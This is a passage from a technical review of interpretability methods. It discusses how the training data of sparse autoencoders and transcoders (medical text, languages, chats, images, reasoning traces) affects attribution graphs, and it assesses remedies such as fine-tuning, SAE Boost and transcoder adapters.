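At least for reasoning models, the change in the MLPs matters a great deal. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains small transcoders to predict the difference between the MLPs of a base model and those of a version fine-tuned to reason step by step. Its baseline was the reasoning model with the base model's MLPs swapped in. This hybrid showed little sign of reasoning, and its accuracy and answer length on mathematics and science benchmarks were similar to the base model's. Adding the difference predicted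 by the transcoders restored the length of the answers and most of the gain in accuracy. A perfect transcoder of the base MLPs would behave like the hybrid, so error nodes in the local replacement model would have to account for much of what fine-tuning changed in the MLPs.

Fine-tuning for chat may change the MLPs less than fine-tuning for reasoning does, and refusal may depend on the MLPs less than reasoning does. A direct test would repeat the Qwen experiment's four combinations of text and weights, this time with transcoders and several seeds, and compare the errors at the control tokens of refused requests. The chat-tuned transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 don't settle the question alone, because they differ from the base versions in both text and weights.

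## Specialised domains, rare languages and other inputs

The frequency argument applies to any input that is rare on the web, so medical questions, Arabic sentences and images could cause the same problems as refusals. Researchers have applied dictionaries to all of these, but usually to study the model rather than the dictionary. Of the studies below, only the one on medical text compares how well a specialised and a general dictionary reconstruct the same kind of input.

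### Medical text

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue for training dictionaries on one domain at a time instead of making general ones ever larger. They trained SAEs with between 16,384 and about a million features on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their corpus was 195,000 medical questions with answers, about 50 million tokens in total, and they trained each SAE on 49 million. They compared these SAEs with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google had trained on broad text for the same models.

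The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every level of sparsity, and the model's loss rose less when their reconstructions replaced the activations. O'Neill and colleagues do not say whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. If a general SAE explained 70% of the variance, a 20-point increase would cut the FVU from 0.30 to 0.10, while a 20% relative increase would cut it to 0.16. Either way, the gain looks larger than the 6-point difference between the web and chat SAEs for Qwen.

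Some of the gain may be unrelated to medicine. About 94% of the examples come from a single collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers put every example into the same layout so that the SAEs would need fewer features for the structure of the text. An SAE trained on this corpus learns the layout along with the subject. Training another SAE on law exams in the same layout would show how much each contributes. The paper also describes no held-out test set, so the medical SAEs may have been trained on the test passages, although a single pass over the text limits how much they could memorise.

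### What narrowing the domain removes

Part of a general SAE's error persists even in very large dictionaries, so it can look irreducible. O'Neill and colleagues argue that much of it comes from features for which a general SAE has no room. To test this, they split the error as the earlier study of SAE "dark matter" did, into a linearly predictable part, which should contain most of the missing features, and a nonlinear part. If $R^2$ is the predictable share of the error, the nonlinear part is roughly

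$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} \approx \text{FVU} \times (1 - R^2).$$

The researchers give the values only in a plot. They describe the medical SAEs' error as less linearly predictable than Gemma Scope's, with a higher $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$. They conclude that the remaining error is smaller and more purely nonlinear.

The total error shrank, but the nonlinear part apparently did not. $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ is a share of the activations' total variance, so a higher value means more nonlinear error, not just a larger share of the SAE's error. In an invented example, a general SAE with an FVU of 0.40 and an $R^2$ of 0.50 has a nonlinear error of $0.40 \times (1 - 0.50) = 0.20$. A medical SAE with an FVU of 0.24 and an $R^2$ of 0.10 has $0.24 \times (1 - 0.10) = 0.216$, so its lower total error comes entirely from the linear part. The experiment therefore supports the claim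 that a narrow domain frees room for missing features, but it gives no reason to think that narrowing the domain also removes error that more features could not.

O'Neill and colleagues go further and conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain needs. This does not follow from their averages over all tokens because, as with the refusal direction, an SAE could lack features for many rare diagnoses and still leave little linear error.

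The features learned from medical text are clearly more medical than Gemma Scope's. The paper lists ten features of a medical SAE, including ones for infectious mononucleosis, femur injuries and hair cells in the ear. It also lists nine Gemma Scope features that activate on medical text, including ones for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of each feature, and a language model then used the explanation to predict which passages would activate the feature. The F1 score combines the share of predicted passages that did activate the feature with the share of activating passages found, and a perfect score is 1.

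Both lists have an average F1 of about 0.95. F1 measures how well someone can predict when a feature fires, and a feature for the word "often" is at least as easy to predict as one for a disease. The first list is far more useful for tracing a diagnosis, although one of the medical features responds to the letter sequence "lapse" in words such as "prolapse". O'Neill and colleagues report higher scores for the medical SAE overall, but it had 65,000 features and the SAE they compared it with had 32,000, so its size may have helped.

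### Features that do not carry over

Researchers can miss a suitable feature in a dictionary because they searched for it with the wrong text. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether SAE features indicate that a question has no answer in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31 of a chat version of Gemma 2. They looked for single features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They then tested these features on four other datasets.

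The best features at layer 31 were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations. On other datasets, several features worked well on equations with an unknown variable and a few worked on another set of passage questions, but they did badly on yes/no questions. Performance was generally worse at layer 20. Combining features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

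When Heindrich and colleagues searched layer 20 with the other datasets, they found that the dictionary did contain good features for yes/no questions, equations and questions about celebrities, but these were different from those found using SQuAD. Starting the search from the yes/no questions gave considerably worse results, perhaps because that dataset contains only one kind of unanswerable question, made by pairing a passage with a question from a similar example.

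This failure need not increase the error nodes in an attribution graph. A researcher might look for the SQuAD feature in a graph about an unknown celebrity, find it inactive and conclude that the model did not detect the missing information. But the relevant feature could be in the graph under another label. In that case, searching again with examples close to the prompt would help, but retraining the dictionary would not. The failure may also come partly from the model, since the linear probes, which use no dictionary, also transferred unevenly. The model may represent a missing fact and an unfamiliar name differently.

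### Languages

When the makers of an open transcoder do not say what text they trained it on, the share of each language is also unknown. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, avoided this problem by training their own transcoders. They first trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and one model with no English. For each model, they trained a cross-layer transcoder on activations sampled equally from its languages, because they expected uneven sampling to bias the features towards the dominant language.

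To measure how multilingual a feature is, they counted the sequences in each language on which it fires. If $p_l$ is the share of those sequences in language $l$, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l .$$

A feature that fires in only one language scores 0, one that fires equally in two scores 0.43, and one that fires equally in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in early layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the output. The model without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A shared space for several languages therefore does not require English, at least in a model of 178 million parameters.

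The score depends on the dictionary as well as the model. In a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, the score jumped in the last layer. Harrasse and colleagues suspect that the CLT's training caused this, because some features in that layer fired weakly and barely affected reconstruction but greatly affected the score. If such features can distort the score in a dictionary trained on balanced data, a dictionary trained on hardly any Arabic could probably distort it much more.

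Harrasse and colleagues report replacement scores of 0.75 to 0.8 but do not break them down by language. Even balanced dictionaries may not fit all languages equally well. The study's tokenizer, trained on equal amounts of each language, splits an Arabic word into 1.97 tokens on average and an English word into 1.53. With 200 million training tokens shared equally among the languages, a CLT would be trained on about 20 million Arabic words and 26 million English ones. The early layers must also combine the Arabic fragments, which may lengthen the paths in the graph. In the chain formula, with an error share of 0.1 at each node, one extra step lowers the replacement score from 0.66 to 0.59 even if the features are equally good. A fair comparison between languages would therefore use translations of the same sentences and report the FVU as well as the graph scores.

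A step missing from a graph can also be missing from the model. The model trained on 90% English data gave the wrong answer when completing 'The opposite of "men" is' in Arabic. Its graph lacked a group of features about men and women that appeared in the graphs for most of the other languages. The group also appeared in the Arabic graphs of models trained on 50% English or less, and adding it to the failing model's activations produced the right answer. The CLTs were trained on equal amounts of each language, so the model probably lacked the step.

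A dictionary trained mostly on English could produce the same gap even when the model does perform the step. If the model answers correctly, the missing step is more likely to be in the error nodes, although the model could also have reached the answer another way. A wrong answer could be due to either the model or the dictionary. Getting the right answer after adding the features does not show whether the model performs the step on its own, because pushing the activations towards "women" would probably work in both cases.

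### Why a model might seem to compute in English

A missing language-specific feature could make a model look as if it translated the prompt into English. This is an inference, since Harrasse and colleagues trained only balanced dictionaries and did not test it. Suppose an MLP writes $m + r$ for the Arabic word for "big" and $m + e$ for the English word, where $m$ is the meaning shared across languages, $r$ is specific to Arabic and $e$ is specific to English. Let $m$, $r$ and $e$ be orthogonal unit vectors.

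A dictionary trained mostly on English might have a feature for $m + e$ and none for $m$ or $r$. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the activation $z$ that best fits the Arabic word minimises

$$\lVert m + r - z(m + e) \rVert^2 = (1-z)^2 + 1 + z^2,$$

which gives $z = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The transcoder then predicts $\tfrac{1}{2}m + \tfrac{1}{2}e$, and the error node contains

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m + r - \tfrac{1}{2}e.$$

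A later feature that reads $m$ gets half of its input from a node labelled with the English word "big" and half from the error node. The MLP's output never contained the English component $e$, and the error node cancels it exactly. But a reader who follows the labelled nodes will see an Arabic word activating an English one. Even a feature for $m$ alone will look English if all its example passages are in English.

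This mechanism does not account for all the evidence that models favour English. Harrasse and colleagues cite earlier work with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations directly into words without a learned dictionary. That work found English words in the middle layers before words in the target language appeared. In Harrasse and colleagues' own graphs, a few late features each fire on at least half of the tokens in one language and help determine the output language. The dominant language had fewer of these features, which fits a suggestion in Anthropic's earlier case study of Haiku that English is the default output. The CLTs are unlikely to have caused this difference, because the training text was balanced.

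They also report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to other languages are specific to English too, but this result is harder to use. They define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences on which it fires are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if its sequences were split exactly evenly between them, so the figures must come from some other calculation.

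A direct test of the inference would be to train two more CLTs for the model with equal shares of each language, one mostly on English text and one mostly on German. If graphs of the same Chinese prompts seemed to pass through English with the first CLT and through German with the second, the dictionary would be responsible for the difference.

### Reasoning traces

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* traces reasoning but trains its transcoders on general web text. For a large and diverse training set, the researchers chose 10 billion tokens of RedPajama-V2. They trained one transcoder with 131,072 features for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then drew graphs of that model's own solutions to Boolean expressions, arithmetic problems and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. They also trained a classifier to detect incorrect steps from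 statistics of the graphs.

The researchers suspected that instruction data might improve the features, so they trained the transcoders for one more pass over LMSYS-Chat-1M and repeated the test. In the table, AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks incorrect steps above correct ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps the classifier flags when it catches 95% of the incorrect ones.

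| Problems | AUROC, web text | AUROC, web text and chats | False alarms, web text | False alarms, web text and chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 76.0 | 79.2% | 66.8% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 91.4 | 37.1% | 38.5% |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 72.0 | 79.6% | 83.3% |

Training on the chats did not consistently improve the results. The largest change, in the false alarms for Boolean problems, is also among the least reliable, because only about 0.2% of those steps, or roughly 50 in the test set, were incorrect. The researchers relate the result to the earlier finding that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models. But both versions of their transcoders used activations from the same chat model, so only the training data differed.

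The experiment is also a weak test of data shift. The classifier uses statistics such as the number of active features and the density of the graph, so it can succeed even if every feature has the wrong label. It also learned from new graphs for each dictionary, so it could adapt to that dictionary's errors. The researchers show how the transcoders' training loss fell but do not compare reconstruction error on web text and on reasoning steps.

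The classifiers did not transfer well between kinds of problem. One trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0 on GSM8K, compared with 70.2 for one trained on GSM8K. The researchers take this to mean that mistakes in different tasks leave different patterns in the computation. The transcoders may also fit expressions full of brackets better or worse than sentences, which would change the graph statistics even if the mistakes were alike. Comparing the transcoders' error on correct steps across the three tasks would help separate these explanations.

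At least one feature from the web-trained dictionary helped trace a mistake. The model had evaluated $7 \times ((5+9)+7)$ by multiplying 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. The graph contained a very active multiplication feature in the last layer, and when the researchers set it to zero, the model did the addition first and got 147. Arithmetic is common on the web, so the frequency argument gives reason to expect such a feature. It gives less reason to expect features for steps in which a model doubts or revises its own work. The researchers deliberately avoided reasoning models that search and backtrack. Zhuo and colleagues included reasoning traces in their CLT's training text but report no separate error for them.

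### Images

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer transcoders for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. A separate vision encoder turns each image into 256 vectors, which the language model processes like tokens. The transcoders replace only the language model's MLPs, so paths in a graph can lead back to these vectors but not into the encoder.

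The training set combined 144,000 text passages of 2,048 tokens, 144,000 captioned photographs from ImageNet and 72,000 images with questions and answers. Yang and colleagues chose this mixture to cover a broad range of visual and verbal concepts. Images appear in 60% of the examples but account for only about 16% of the tokens, not counting captions and questions, because each text passage has eight times as many tokens as an image.

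With this mixture, the transcoders had a lower FVU at every layer than transcoders trained only on text. Yang and colleagues measured each set on its own kind of data, so the difference doesn't show that image training helps. Image tokens may be easier to predict, for instance because neighbouring parts of a photograph are alike. To measure the mismatch, they would have to run both sets on images and compare their FVU.

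Labelling was a problem even with transcoders trained on images. For a graph of a sea otter, Yang and colleagues added 30 photographs of sea otters to the examples used to interpret the features, which made the features easier to understand. But a feature for sea mammals in general will look like an otter feature if most of the examples are otters. They also found a feature for sea lions in that graph, probably because sea lions and sea otters look similar.

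One of Yang and colleagues' graphs shows how hard it can be to explain an absent feature. When the model was shown a hand with six fingers, it answered that there were five. The graph led from the image to a feature that combined the look of a hand with the number five, and then to the answer. They found no feature for six or for six objects, although another graph had contained one for groups of three. They suspect that the vision encoder failed to represent the extra finger or that the model ignored it. The model scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits, which fits both explanations.

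The transcoders might also lack the feature, since photographs of exactly six similar objects are probably uncommon in their training set. A linear probe trained to count fingers from the encoder's output would show whether the information reached the language model. If it did, separate probes on the MLP outputs and the transcoders' predictions could show whether the language model or the transcoders had lost it.

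## Retraining and extending dictionaries for the target text

When a transcoder lacks features for a kind of prompt, researchers can change its training text, train it further or add features to it. Nearly all published tests of these remedies use SAEs, and most report average error or average loss. Those averages can improve without the missing features appearing, so they measure only part of what matters for circuit tracing.

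### More text on the topic

The simplest remedy is to add text about the target topic to the training data and retrain. Anthropic's researchers tried this when they were looking for features about one kind of scientific misuse in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that even the SAE with 34 million features had few that were specific to the topic, and the most relevant ones covered dangerous or illegal items in general. After the researchers added synthetic text about the topic to the training mix and retrained, the features that best predicted harmful prompts were about particular aspects of the topic.

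The frequency argument predicts this result, but the evidence is limited. Anthropic does not report how many new features there were and presents the result as preliminary.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE features to recognise harmful prompts about one topic. When the SAE's training data oversampled text on that topic, the classifiers did better on every test set except the one labelled "human". The other test sets were synthetic, like the added training text, so some of the improvement may come from a shared style.

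They also found that the chat format has to match. If the model was trained with tags that mark the human's and the assistant's turns, the text for the SAE and the classifier needs the same tags. Adding them to the classifier's prompts improved the results even before any oversampling. A researcher who oversamples refusals without the tags might therefore get little benefit.

Oversampling requires a complete new training run.

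### Training on the target text alone

O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical SAEs only on medical text, the extreme case of oversampling. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) had earlier proposed specialised SAEs for rare concepts in a subdomain. Researchers can also start from an existing general dictionary.

In 2024, researchers compared three methods on Gemma 2B, using textbooks in subjects such as biology, physics and economics, with only 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. The general SAE, trained on web text, had 16 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. The new SAEs had twice as many features as dimensions.

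| Method | Model's loss on the textbooks | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the general SAE | Among the lowest | Nearly the same as before |
| Train a small SAE from scratch on the textbooks | Among the lowest | More common on web text, less specific to the subject |
| Train a small SAE on the general SAE's error | Slightly higher | Rarer on web text, less like the old ones, more specific |

Fine-tuning gave a low loss but produced no new features. The encoder vectors hardly changed, so the features still fired on the same passages and would have received the same labels. The researchers describe every feature as becoming very slightly more about physics. In an attribution graph, such a dictionary would shrink the error nodes without adding a node for the missing step.

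Two people rated 100 features from each of the small SAEs for college mathematics without knowing which SAE they came from. The features trained on the error were rated more specific to mathematics, and biology textbooks gave a similar result. The ratings are subjective and cover a single model, but they suggest that loss is a poor way to choose a method, because the method with the slightly worse loss found the features that were most likely to be missing.

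### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

McDougall and colleagues made the chat versions of Gemma Scope 2 by fine-tuning the base models' dictionaries on the chat models' activations. To collect these activations, they had each Gemma 3 chat model answer user prompts from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, and from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They did this for transcoders and CLTs as well as SAEs.

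Training on the chat model's rollouts makes sense because the answers in a public dataset mostly come from other models. A researcher who traces a refusal by Gemma wants to explain words that Gemma would write. Using rollouts also reduces data shift and model shift, because the chat model supplies both the text and the activations.

McDougall and colleagues say they started from the base dictionary because training converges faster, the number of active features stays more stable, and researchers can compare the two versions directly. They also cite earlier Google DeepMind work suggesting that a base dictionary can adapt to a chat model without re-initialising many of its features. But they do not report how much the fine-tuning improved accuracy on chats, for either SAEs or transcoders.

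The closest evidence comes from earlier work by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who in 2025 tried several ways of training SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for this model were trained on its activations for pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no answers from the model. The researchers suspected that these SAEs had missed features specific to chat.

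New SAEs trained from scratch on chats alone and old SAEs fine-tuned on chats both detected harmful requests better than the original SAEs, with little difference between the two. Re-initialising some of the features before fine-tuning, in case all the old ones were already in use and could not adapt, made no significant difference to detection. It also lowered the automatic interpretability scores, perhaps because the new features had only a short training run. Adding the test's own refusal prompts to the fine-tuning text did not help measurably either.

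They recommend fine-tuning as the default because it is the easiest method. This is reasonable, although they acknowledge that a noisy test might have hidden real differences. A further concern is that fine-tuning improved the loss in the textbook experiment without changing what the features meant. In the chat experiment, however, the best single feature detected harmful requests considerably better after fine-tuning.

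### Did chat training find harmful intent?

Smith and colleagues asked whether SAE features could detect harmful intent as well as a linear probe on the activations, a stricter question than which SAE was best. They labelled a prompt as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, even if a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to comply) had stopped the model from refusing.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks. The harmless ones included harmful-looking text with an innocent task attached, such as counting its words. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks. The linear probe was nearly perfect on these too, with an AUROC above 0.999, so the model's layer 20 activations contained the information the probe needed to classify them.

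Single SAE features did much worse than the linear probe and could not fit the training set. Probes that combined about 20 features fitted it but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. This test is more relevant to circuit tracing because it measures how much information the dictionary keeps, without requiring the concept to fit into a few features. On the new prompts, probes on the old SAE's reconstructions had an AUROC 0.048 lower than probes on the original activations. For the fine-tuned SAE, the gap was 0.039, so chat training removed about a fifth of the loss.

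Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. But researchers disagree about what such comparisons reveal about a dictionary. Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe in this test, because harmful intent could depend on many concepts at once. A classifier limited to a few features would then fail however good the features were. Neel Nanda, who worked on the project, replied that a large gap still suggests the SAEs did not find the right concepts, either because the SAEs are poor or because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model.

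Marks's objection applies to the probes on a few features, but it is weaker against the probes on reconstructions, which could use everything the SAE kept. So even after chat training, the SAE probably discarded some information about harmful intent in the model's activations. A probe cannot show whether this information affected the model's refusals.

### A second dictionary for the error

Fine-tuning can overwrite old features. To avoid this, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the old SAE unchanged and train a small second one on its error, like the most successful method in the textbook ratings. They call it SAE Boost. It works as follows:

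1. Freeze a trained general SAE.
2. Run the model on text from the target domain. For each activation $x$, compute the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and its error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Train a second SAE that reads $x$ and predicts $e$.
4. When analysing a prompt, run both SAEs and add their outputs.

The second SAE computes

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{new}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{new}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{new}}\right),$$

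where $\sigma$ is the function that keeps only a few features active. Training minimises $\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$ plus a sparsity penalty. The complete reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$.

Koriagin and colleagues leave out the second SAE's constant decoder term, $b_{\text{dec}}$, so its output is exactly zero unless one of its features is active. Including the term would correct every token by the average error of the target domain, even on a web page where none of those features fired.

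The main tests used layer 24 of the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The general SAE was trained on educational web pages and had about 50 active features per token. The second SAEs each had 1,024 features, with about five active per token, and were each trained on a billion tokens from one domain. The table shows explained variance. For general web text, it gives the range across the three adapted dictionaries.

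| Method | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian | General web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE alone | 0.693 | 0.571 | 0.455 | 0.719 |
| Second SAE on the error | 0.774 | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.719 |
| New features inside the old SAE | 0.774 | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.708–0.716 |
| Fine-tuning all features | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.829 | 0.448–0.517 |

For Russian, five extra active features per token cut the FVU from 0.545 to 0.275, and the model's loss with the SAE in place fell from 4.72 to 2.06. Six other languages showed similar improvements, the largest for Japanese, where explained variance rose from 0.348 to 0.695. With a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry and UN debates gained about as much as with Qwen, but explained variance on Russian rose only from 0.657 to 0.713. That SAE was already much better on Russian than the Qwen one, so the benefit depends on what the old dictionary lacks.

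The new features also seem relevant to the target text. One fires on oxygen in chemical contexts, while the three features most similar to it in the general SAE were about numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

Adding new features to the old SAE and training only those worked almost as well. It explained slightly more variance in chemistry and Russian but used more active features, such as 71 per token on Russian instead of 62. On UN debates, Koriagin and colleagues also tried a second SAE with ten active features, which performed very similarly to the enlarged SAE at similar sparsity. The second SAE reached 0.781 with 66 active features in total, and the enlarged SAE reached 0.774 with 64.

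This is unsurprising because, if the old features keep firing as before, the error of the enlarged SAE is $x - (\hat{x} + \hat{e}) = e - \hat{e}$, which is exactly what the second SAE minimises. The main difference is probably that new and old features in a single dictionary compete to be active. Freezing the old dictionary and training new features on domain text matters more than whether the two sets of features form one SAE or two.

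Several second SAEs can run together. Running all three lowered explained variance from 0.774 to 0.770 on UN debates and from 0.719 to 0.715 on general text. A researcher could in principle keep one general dictionary and add extensions for chats, medicine and Arabic as needed.

However, the method needs a lot of text. When the second SAE had trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, its badly formed features could fire on general text and lower the explained variance there by up to 31%. Koriagin and colleagues give two figures for how many tokens are enough to avoid this problem, 50 million and 200 million. O'Neill and colleagues' entire medical corpus had about 50 million tokens, and refusals make up only a small part of most chat datasets.

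### The same step for a transcoder

Koriagin and colleagues worked only with SAEs. Extending the method to a transcoder $T$ is straightforward on paper, though no published test of it turned up. The target becomes the MLP's output minus the transcoder's prediction:

$$e = \text{MLP}(x) - T(x).$$

A small second transcoder reads the same input $x$ and predicts $e$ with the formula above, again without a decoder constant. Training minimises $\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$ plus the sparsity penalty while $T$ stays frozen. In the attribution graph, the new features appear next to the old ones, and the error node becomes $e - \hat{e}$, which can be smaller or larger than $e$.

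In the refusal example, a good new feature would account for most of the 6 units that the error node contributed to the refusal feature, and a researcher could trace the new feature back through the graph to the words of the request.

The second transcoder has to read the MLP input $x$, not the first transcoder's error. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) studies a related method in which each new SAE takes the error left by the previous ones as input and reconstructs it. This causes no difficulty for SAEs, because the error depends only on the activation and the first SAE, but computing a transcoder's error requires running the original MLP. A feature that read this error would take its input from the computation the graph is supposed to explain, and its edges could not be traced through that computation.

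Training new features on the old transcoder's error can also leave part of an effect credited to the wrong feature. Suppose the old transcoder has no feature for harmful requests, but its feature for warning notices supplies 4 of the 6 units of the effect on refusal. The error contains only the other 2, so the new feature learns to supply 2. The graph would gain a correctly labelled node but still attribute two thirds of the effect to a warning notice. If the warning feature supplied 8 units, the new feature would learn to subtract 2 and might appear to oppose the refusal. Retraining or fine-tuning the whole transcoder could correct the warning feature, but a method that freezes it cannot.

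Some of the error may come from old features, because a penalty on the sum of activations makes them fire too weakly and leaves a remnant in each feature's direction. Bricken and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on the SAE's error worked about as well as classifiers trained on its features, which they suggest these remnants might explain. A second dictionary trained on the error could then learn copies of old features. This did not seem to be a large problem for Koriagin and colleagues, whose new features resembled the old ones less than those from alternative methods did. Dictionaries with TopK or JumpReLU should also leave smaller remnants.

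### Modelling only the change in the MLPs

Transcoder adapters address only the part of the error that comes from model shift. They keep the base model's MLP and train a transcoder $T$ to predict what fine-tuning changed:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x).$$

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* applies this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version of it that DeepSeek trained to reason step by step. The adapter has 8,192 features in each of 28 layers and was trained on about 380 million tokens of reasoning transcripts. Training penalises differences in the model's hidden states and final predictions. It also penalises errors that appear when some layers come from the real model and others from the approximation. Without the penalty on these mixed-layer errors, the hidden states still matched well, but mixing the layers changed the predictions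 much more.

The hybrid of the reasoning model and the base model's MLPs predicted a different most likely next token from the original reasoning model in 28.5% of cases. Adding the adapter reduced this to between 13.6% and 9.2%, depending on sparsity. The adapter used only 0.1 to 10 active features per layer and token, whereas ordinary transcoders typically need tens or hundreds. The difference between two MLPs is evidently much simpler to describe than an entire MLP.

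The remaining disagreement may come partly from data shift. Another model, QwQ-32B, wrote the transcripts, and fine-tuning complete MLPs on them still left 8.5% disagreement, so the densest adapter did almost as well as this kind of training text seemed to allow. Transcripts from the reasoning model itself might have lowered disagreement for both the adapter and the MLPs, which would be another reason to use rollouts.

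*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* also uses the adapters to build attribution graphs, and traces hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, 2.4% of the total. Removing these features more than halved answer length, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The same tool could show what chat training added to the MLPs' role in a refusal.

But an adapter has no features for what the base MLPs already did. If a refusal depends mostly on old features that fire in new places, as the Qwen experiment suggests, much of the explanation could lie in the base MLPs or in changes to attention, which the adapter also leaves out. Even on reasoning transcripts, an automatic classifier judged only 8.6% of the adapter's features to be about reasoning. Almost half looked like ordinary language features, and another 37% were about technical subjects. An adapter for a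 chat model might likewise contain many features not clearly related to refusals.

### Lost features and old labels

Fine-tuning all features on one domain gave by far the best results there, but on general text explained variance fell from 0.719 to about 0.5 and the number of active features per token rose from 50 to between 66 and 95. A researcher who traces only chemistry prompts might accept this, since accuracy measured on chemical texts already covers the ordinary words in them. But the dictionary would be poorly suited to comparing chemistry prompts with web prompts, because its error would be higher on the web text used as the control.

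The amount of training appears to matter a great deal. A few million tokens of textbooks hardly changed the encoder vectors, whereas a billion tokens of UN debates erased much of the general dictionary. A good compromise may lie somewhere in between. Koriagin and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning runs of different lengths and mixtures, and found that it better balanced general and target text. They advise monitoring both during training. Even that may not be enough. In Friedman and Song's failed fine-tune, the loss on general text returned to normal, but the graph of the edited fact did not improve.

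Fine-tuning that barely changes the features lets researchers keep the old labels, but it probably adds few new concepts to the dictionary. If the features change a lot, the old labels may be wrong. For example, a feature labelled "warning notices" might come to represent refusals, and a website that still showed the old label would lead readers to credit the wrong concept, which is the error the training was meant to remove. It is therefore worth comparing each feature's encoder and decoder vectors before and after fine-tuning, and collecting new example passages, including some from chats, for the features that moved. Training a second dictionary avoids this problem for the old features because it leaves them unchanged.

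### Combined features and memorised text

Narrow training text can also make a dictionary too detailed. One of the researchers behind the Qwen experiment guessed that training only on refusals could cause an inconvenient amount of feature splitting. With few concepts to learn, the SAE would have spare features for narrow combinations of them.

The sparsity penalty explains why this would happen. Suppose two concepts occur together at a share $p$ of the tokens. Two separate features cost $2\lambda$ there, while one feature for the combination costs $\lambda$. The combined feature saves

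$$p\,\lambda$$

even if it does not improve the prediction at all. On web text, a particular crime and a polite request for instructions seldom coincide, so the saving is tiny. In a collection of harmful requests they may coincide often. The graph could then have one node for "polite requests about this crime" where the model processed the crime and the request separately. A smaller dictionary reduces the room for such features.

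Exact repetition is the extreme case. If the same activation accounts for a share $r$ of the training data and normally needs $n$ active features, a single feature that reproduces the output for this one input saves

$$r\,(n-1)\,\lambda.$$

With the illustrative values $\lambda = 1$, $n = 50$ and $r$ of one in 10,000, the saving is 0.0049. An equally common genuine concept gained only 0.0003 in the worked example on training frequency. A transcoder can therefore save more by memorising a repeated example than by learning a new concept.

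Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows that transcoders do this at least in a toy model. The model computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, with two neurons per input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random inputs, a transcoder recovers almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, with 1 in the first three inputs and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a special feature for this point that output the complete answer, and the ordinary features for the three inputs shifted so that they no longer fired on that point.

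The transcoder's output was still correct, but the model it imitated does not treat that point specially. A graph would show one step where the model performs three independent ones. In Olah's experiments, such features appeared when repetition and sparsity pressure were both strong enough, and the product of the two determined whether they formed. The formula above contains the same product, $r\lambda$.

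Chat data is repetitive, since every conversation contains the same control tokens and many refusals begin with the same apology. A transcoder fine-tuned on rollouts could learn a single feature that recognises a stock refusal and predicts its next word, even if the model chose that word through several steps. Error nodes would not reveal this, because the transcoder's prediction would still be accurate. Such a feature may still be correct, because the chat model has also seen many similar refusals and may have memorised the phrase. Removing duplicates from the transcoder's training text would reduce the risk, and rewording the prompt could show whether the feature depends on one exact phrase.

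Olah also tried a fix called Jacobian matching. It adds a penalty on the difference between the derivatives of the MLP and those of the transcoder:

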